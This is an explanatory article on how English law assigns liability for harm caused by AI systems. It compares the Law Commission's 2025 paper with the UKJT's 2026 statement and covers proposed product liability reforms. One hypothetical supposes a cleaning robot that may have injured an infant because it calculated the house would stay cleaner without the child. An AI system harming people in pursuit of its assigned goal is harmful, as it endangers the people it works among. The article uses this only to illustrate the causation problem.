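People injured by an AI system can sue the companies behind it without the law creating a new kind of legal person, but they will win only if the law makes one of those companies liable. The Law Commission warned in its 2025 discussion paper that liability gaps might arise, whereas the UKJT was confident in its legal statement of July 2026 that existing English law could deal with most AI harms. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because the UKJT was predicting how courts will apply the present law, while the Commission was looking for places where that law might need reform.

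### How a liability gap could arise

The Law Commission began with two features of modern AI. Autonomy is the ability to complete a task with little or no human control, and adaptiveness is the ability to learn and so behave differently over time. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, once made a move that baffled expert observers and later proved to be good. Nobody had taught it that strategy. An AI system can also surprise its makers by causing harm, and the victim must then connect that harm to something a person or company did.

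To establish this connection in a negligence claim, the claimant must usually show that the harm would not have happened "but for" the defendant's carelessness, and that harm of this kind was reasonably foreseeable. The defendant may reply that some unconnected later event broke the chain of causation. The Commission thought developers might argue that an AI system's unexpected output was such an event.

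It gave the example of a domestic robot that injures an infant while cleaning. The makers had designed the robot to recognise people and avoid hurting them, and it had never hurt anyone in an enormous number of tests. Nobody knows whether it mistook the child for rubbish or calculated that the house would stay cleaner with the child out of the way. The makers' best defence is that they took every reasonable precaution. If they did, they were not careless, and a negligence claim fails. They could also argue that the injury was unforeseeable, but this defence is weaker because a risk can be foreseeable even if it is very small and nobody foresaw exactly how the accident would happen. The family could still sue under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, since a robot is a tangible product, but would have to prove that it was defective.

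The family may struggle to prove anything about the robot's reasoning. AI systems are enormous mathematical functions, and even their developers often cannot explain a particular output. A system's own explanation may be unreliable too. An expert might find an explanation, but experts are expensive, and the developer may refuse to release technical details that it regards as trade secrets. The Commission cited *State v Loomis*, a Wisconsin case about an offender whose sentence depended partly on a program's estimate of his risk of reoffending. The program's method was a trade secret. He challenged the sentence and lost, partly because the estimate had not been the only factor.

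The claimant also has to choose whom to sue. In another of the Commission's examples, a healthcare provider orders a diagnostic tool from a contractor. The contractor adapts a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other firms build on, using data that a specialist company helped to prepare. If the tool misses a patient's tumour, the provider probably owed the patient a duty of care, but it may have used the tool exactly as intended. The data company may have contributed much more to the error, but it has never dealt with the patient, and it is legally unclear whether it owes the patient any duty.

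Courts have dealt with long supply chains before. In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the 1932 case about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, the House of Lords held that a manufacturer could owe a duty to a consumer with whom it had no contract. The Commission accepted that judges might find similar answers for AI. It thought liability gaps were more likely with highly autonomous systems but did not claim to have found one.

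### Why the UKJT expects existing law to cope

The UKJT, which defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous", also accepted that opaque reasoning and complicated supply chains create uncertainty, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's summary. But it thought these difficulties were no greater than those the courts had overcome with earlier technologies. Although the statement is not binding, it may carry weight because English judges have adopted the UKJT's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*.

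The UKJT expects contracts to settle most disputes between firms in a supply chain. A hospital buying a diagnostic tool can require a certain level of accuracy and agree with the seller on who pays if the tool falls short. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the UKJT's view that AI as the subject of a contract poses "no special difficulty".

Negligence matters most when the victim has no relevant contract. A radiologist owes patients a duty of care whether she examines a scan by eye or with AI. The company that made her software may owe them one too, if it knew or should have known that the software was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to spot. The developer of the underlying foundation model is usually less likely to be liable, because the model has so many possible uses that the developer may not have foreseen this one.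 The UKJT also thought a professional could be negligent for failing to use AI, for example if a competent radiologist would have used a system that could have detected a cancer.

Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for wrongs its employees commit at work. It does not cover an AI system's own errors, because a person must have committed the wrong. An employer can still be liable when an employee uses AI carelessly. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the UKJT added an analysis of "non-delegable" duties to the final version of the statement. An organisation cannot escape these duties by giving the work to somebody else. An NHS trust might therefore be liable for a fault in another company's diagnostic tool even if it took all reasonable care. It could then seek a contribution from the developer. This is a strong answer to the supply chain problem, since the patient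 need not find out which firm made the mistake, but it helps only people who are owed such a duty.

On causation, the UKJT pointed to several ways courts already deal with missing evidence. A judge can draw inferences against a defendant who failed to keep records, and experts can run simulations to see whether different safeguards would have prevented the harm. If several firms' carelessness combined to cause a single injury, it may be enough that each made a material contribution. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), workers had been exposed to asbestos by more than one employer, and scientists could not establish whose asbestos had caused the disease. The House of Lords allowed the claims because each employer had materially increased the risk. Courts have so far applied that exception only in personal injury cases.

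These rules make it easier to connect a careless company to the harm, but they do little for someone who was harmed without anyone being careless. The same limit affects the UKJT's boldest conclusion, that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, reads this to mean that developers become more likely to be liable as their systems need less human input. Freshfields reports the conclusion as part of the discussion of causation, which suggests a more modest reading, that a careless company could not escape liability by blaming what its system did autonomously, though a company would still have the ordinary defence that it had been careful.

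The UKJT accepted that when no one is at fault, the risk of harm generally "lies where it falls", so the victim bears the loss. According to A&O Shearman, the UKJT also acknowledged that courts may struggle to impose liability for highly autonomous systems unless they develop the existing rules.

Liability for a chatbot's false statement depends mainly on whose behalf the chatbot made it. A business that puts a chatbot on its website will probably be answerable for what the chatbot tells customers, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*. Someone who passes on text labelled as AI output without vouching for it probably will not be. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal similarly held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, including its chatbot's answers, according to Counsel's *Chatbots duty of care*. Deceit is much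 harder to prove, because the claimant must show that a human intended the false output or was reckless about its truth.

### Green's part in the 2026 statement

Six barristers drafted the statement. According to the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, they consulted a wider group of eight named experts, including Green, who was not on the drafting team. Michael Workman, from the team that produced the 2025 discussion paper, was also in the group.

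The credits do not record what Green advised or whether the drafters accepted it. She might have strengthened one chapter and disagreed with another, and her membership of the UKJT does not commit her to every conclusion. The statement sets out what the law probably is, so an expert could agree that a court would reject a claim and still think that Parliament should change the rule.

Tom Whittaker of the law firm Burges Salmon, another of the eight experts, has commented on the statement under his own name. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, he called it "substantial and authoritative" but wrote that limiting product liability to tangible goods leaves a gap that may need legislation. Only a comment under Green's own name could show which of the statement's conclusions she shares.

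### A holiday booking that goes wrong

The Law Commission used the example of booking a holiday to explain what an AI agent does. A traveller asks the agent to plan and book a trip within a budget. The agent chooses a destination, negotiates a price with the hotel's own AI agent, and books flights and a room. Nothing goes wrong in the Commission's example, but suppose the traveller asked for a refundable room and the agent paid £1,800 for a non-refundable one. The traveller then falls ill, cancels, and loses the money.

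The hotel's AI agent may have wrongly described the room as refundable. If so, the hotel would probably be responsible for that description under the UKJT's approach to chatbots. A court would still have to decide whether the traveller had relied on a statement that only a program had read. The traveller might also argue that there was never a binding contract with the hotel, but Whittaker lists the formation of contracts by AI among the subjects that the UKJT's statement excludes.

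If the traveller's own agent misread the instruction, the obvious defendant is the company that sold the agent. If that company never tested whether the agent could tell a refundable booking from a non-refundable one, the traveller would have a good claim in contract, at least if a court treats the agent as a service. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires a business to provide services to consumers with reasonable care and skill, and the business cannot exclude that duty in its terms. Nothing in the Commission's paper suggests a different result.

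The traveller's position is much worse if the company tested the agent thoroughly and nobody can explain the error. The company took reasonable care, so the contract claim probably fails unless the company promised that every booking would be correct. The traveller has no contract with the foundation model's developer, and English negligence law rarely compensates a purely financial loss like this one unless the defendant took on some responsibility towards the claimant. The traveller will probably bear the £1,800 loss.

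This is a liability gap as the Commission defines it, and the UKJT's account of the law produces the same result. The Commission would then ask whether that result is acceptable, given the reasons for having liability, whereas the UKJT was not asked to propose reforms. Many people would accept the result for one traveller, who chose to delegate the booking and could have checked it. They might think differently if the same error cost 50,000 travellers £1,800 each and the company kept what it had saved by not having people check the bookings.

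The two bodies also give different weight to the cost of proof. If the company kept no record of what its agent did, the UKJT expects that a judge could draw an inference in the traveller's favour. But the case would first have to reach a hearing, and an expert's report on the system could easily cost more than the holiday. The Commission treated such expense as a serious practical obstacle, even where the law provides a claim.

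### The 2026 proposals on product liability

The traveller's claim would be different if the agent had caused a physical injury. Suppose the traveller told the agent about a heart condition, it booked a diving trip anyway, and the traveller was seriously injured on the dive. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the traveller would not have to prove carelessness, but the Act probably does not yet apply to an agent supplied purely as software. The Law Commission is consulting until 14 January 2027 on whether to change this.

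The Commission's provisional definition of "product" would cover software and AI systems, as well as the design features of social media and other online platforms. The Commission would also add online marketplaces, fulfilment companies that store and send out goods for sellers, and producers' UK representatives to the businesses that can be liable. An injured person could then have a business they could practically sue even if the developer was abroad or hard to identify.

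Another proposal addresses opacity by letting a court presume, when proof is exceptionally difficult, that the product was defective unless the defendant proved otherwise. The injured diver might benefit if nobody could work out why the agent ignored the heart condition. The Commission also proposes a "risk-sharing mechanism" for such cases and a clearer framework for deciding what counts as a defect.

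The proposals would cover more kinds of harm. They would create a new framework for psychiatric harm and allow compensation for lost or corrupted data and for damage to property used both privately and for work. Claimants would sometimes have longer to sue. The "long-stop", the final deadline for claims, is now normally ten years after supply. That period would restart if the producer substantially modified the product, and would be 25 years for harm that stays hidden for a long time.

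The Commission would keep the existing defences, with updates for digital products. One of them protects a producer if scientific and technical knowledge at the time of supply was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. AI developers may rely on this defence often, since they cannot fully explain their own systems. Much of the reform's effect will therefore depend on how the Commission updates it. The list of main proposals also omits purely financial loss, so even if Parliament enacted all of them, the traveller with the non-refundable room would probably be no better off.

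Osborne Clarke, a law firm, traces the review to the Law Commission's 2021 consultation on its next programme of work and to consultations by the government's Office for Product Safety and Standards. Respondents to both supported reform of the 1987 Act. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) notes that the European Union had also updated its product liability rules to cover emerging technologies, including AI. Green had put liability for malfunctioning software on her wish list of possible projects in 2020, but this does not show that the review came from her.

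### The Joint Committee's challenge to the UKJT

Two months after the UKJT published its statement, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, reached a much less confident conclusion. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, the committee called the law on AI "patchy and confused" and found gaps that would leave people harmed by AI without redress. It had received more than 70 written submissions and held ten oral evidence sessions.

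The two bodies seem to conflict partly because they addressed different subjects. The committee was concerned with discrimination, privacy and the right to an effective remedy, including in the profiling of prisoners and the use of facial recognition in public places. The UKJT had expressly excluded data protection and the use of AI by public authorities. The UKJT could be right about negligence and the committee right about those subjects.

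The committee's criticism does, however, apply directly to the UKJT's reliance on contracts to divide liability among the firms in a supply chain. The committee objected that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the businesses that use their systems. Those businesses often have less power and are less able to prevent harm. A&O Shearman noticed a similar problem for application developers, which may have to accept liability to customers without being able to recover the money from the foundation model's developer. For example, a small recruitment agency might have to compensate rejected applicants for a fault in a model that it did not build and could not inspect. If the agency became insolvent, the applicants might get nothing, even though it was legally liable to them.

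The committee also pointed out that people often do not know that AI has affected them, a problem that neither flexible negligence law nor a wider definition of "product" can solve. It therefore called for an AI Bill, a new regulator and bans on the most dangerous uses. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the committee's 20 recommendations would also place due diligence duties on developers. A regulator, unlike a court, could investigate a hiring algorithm before any applicant had sued.
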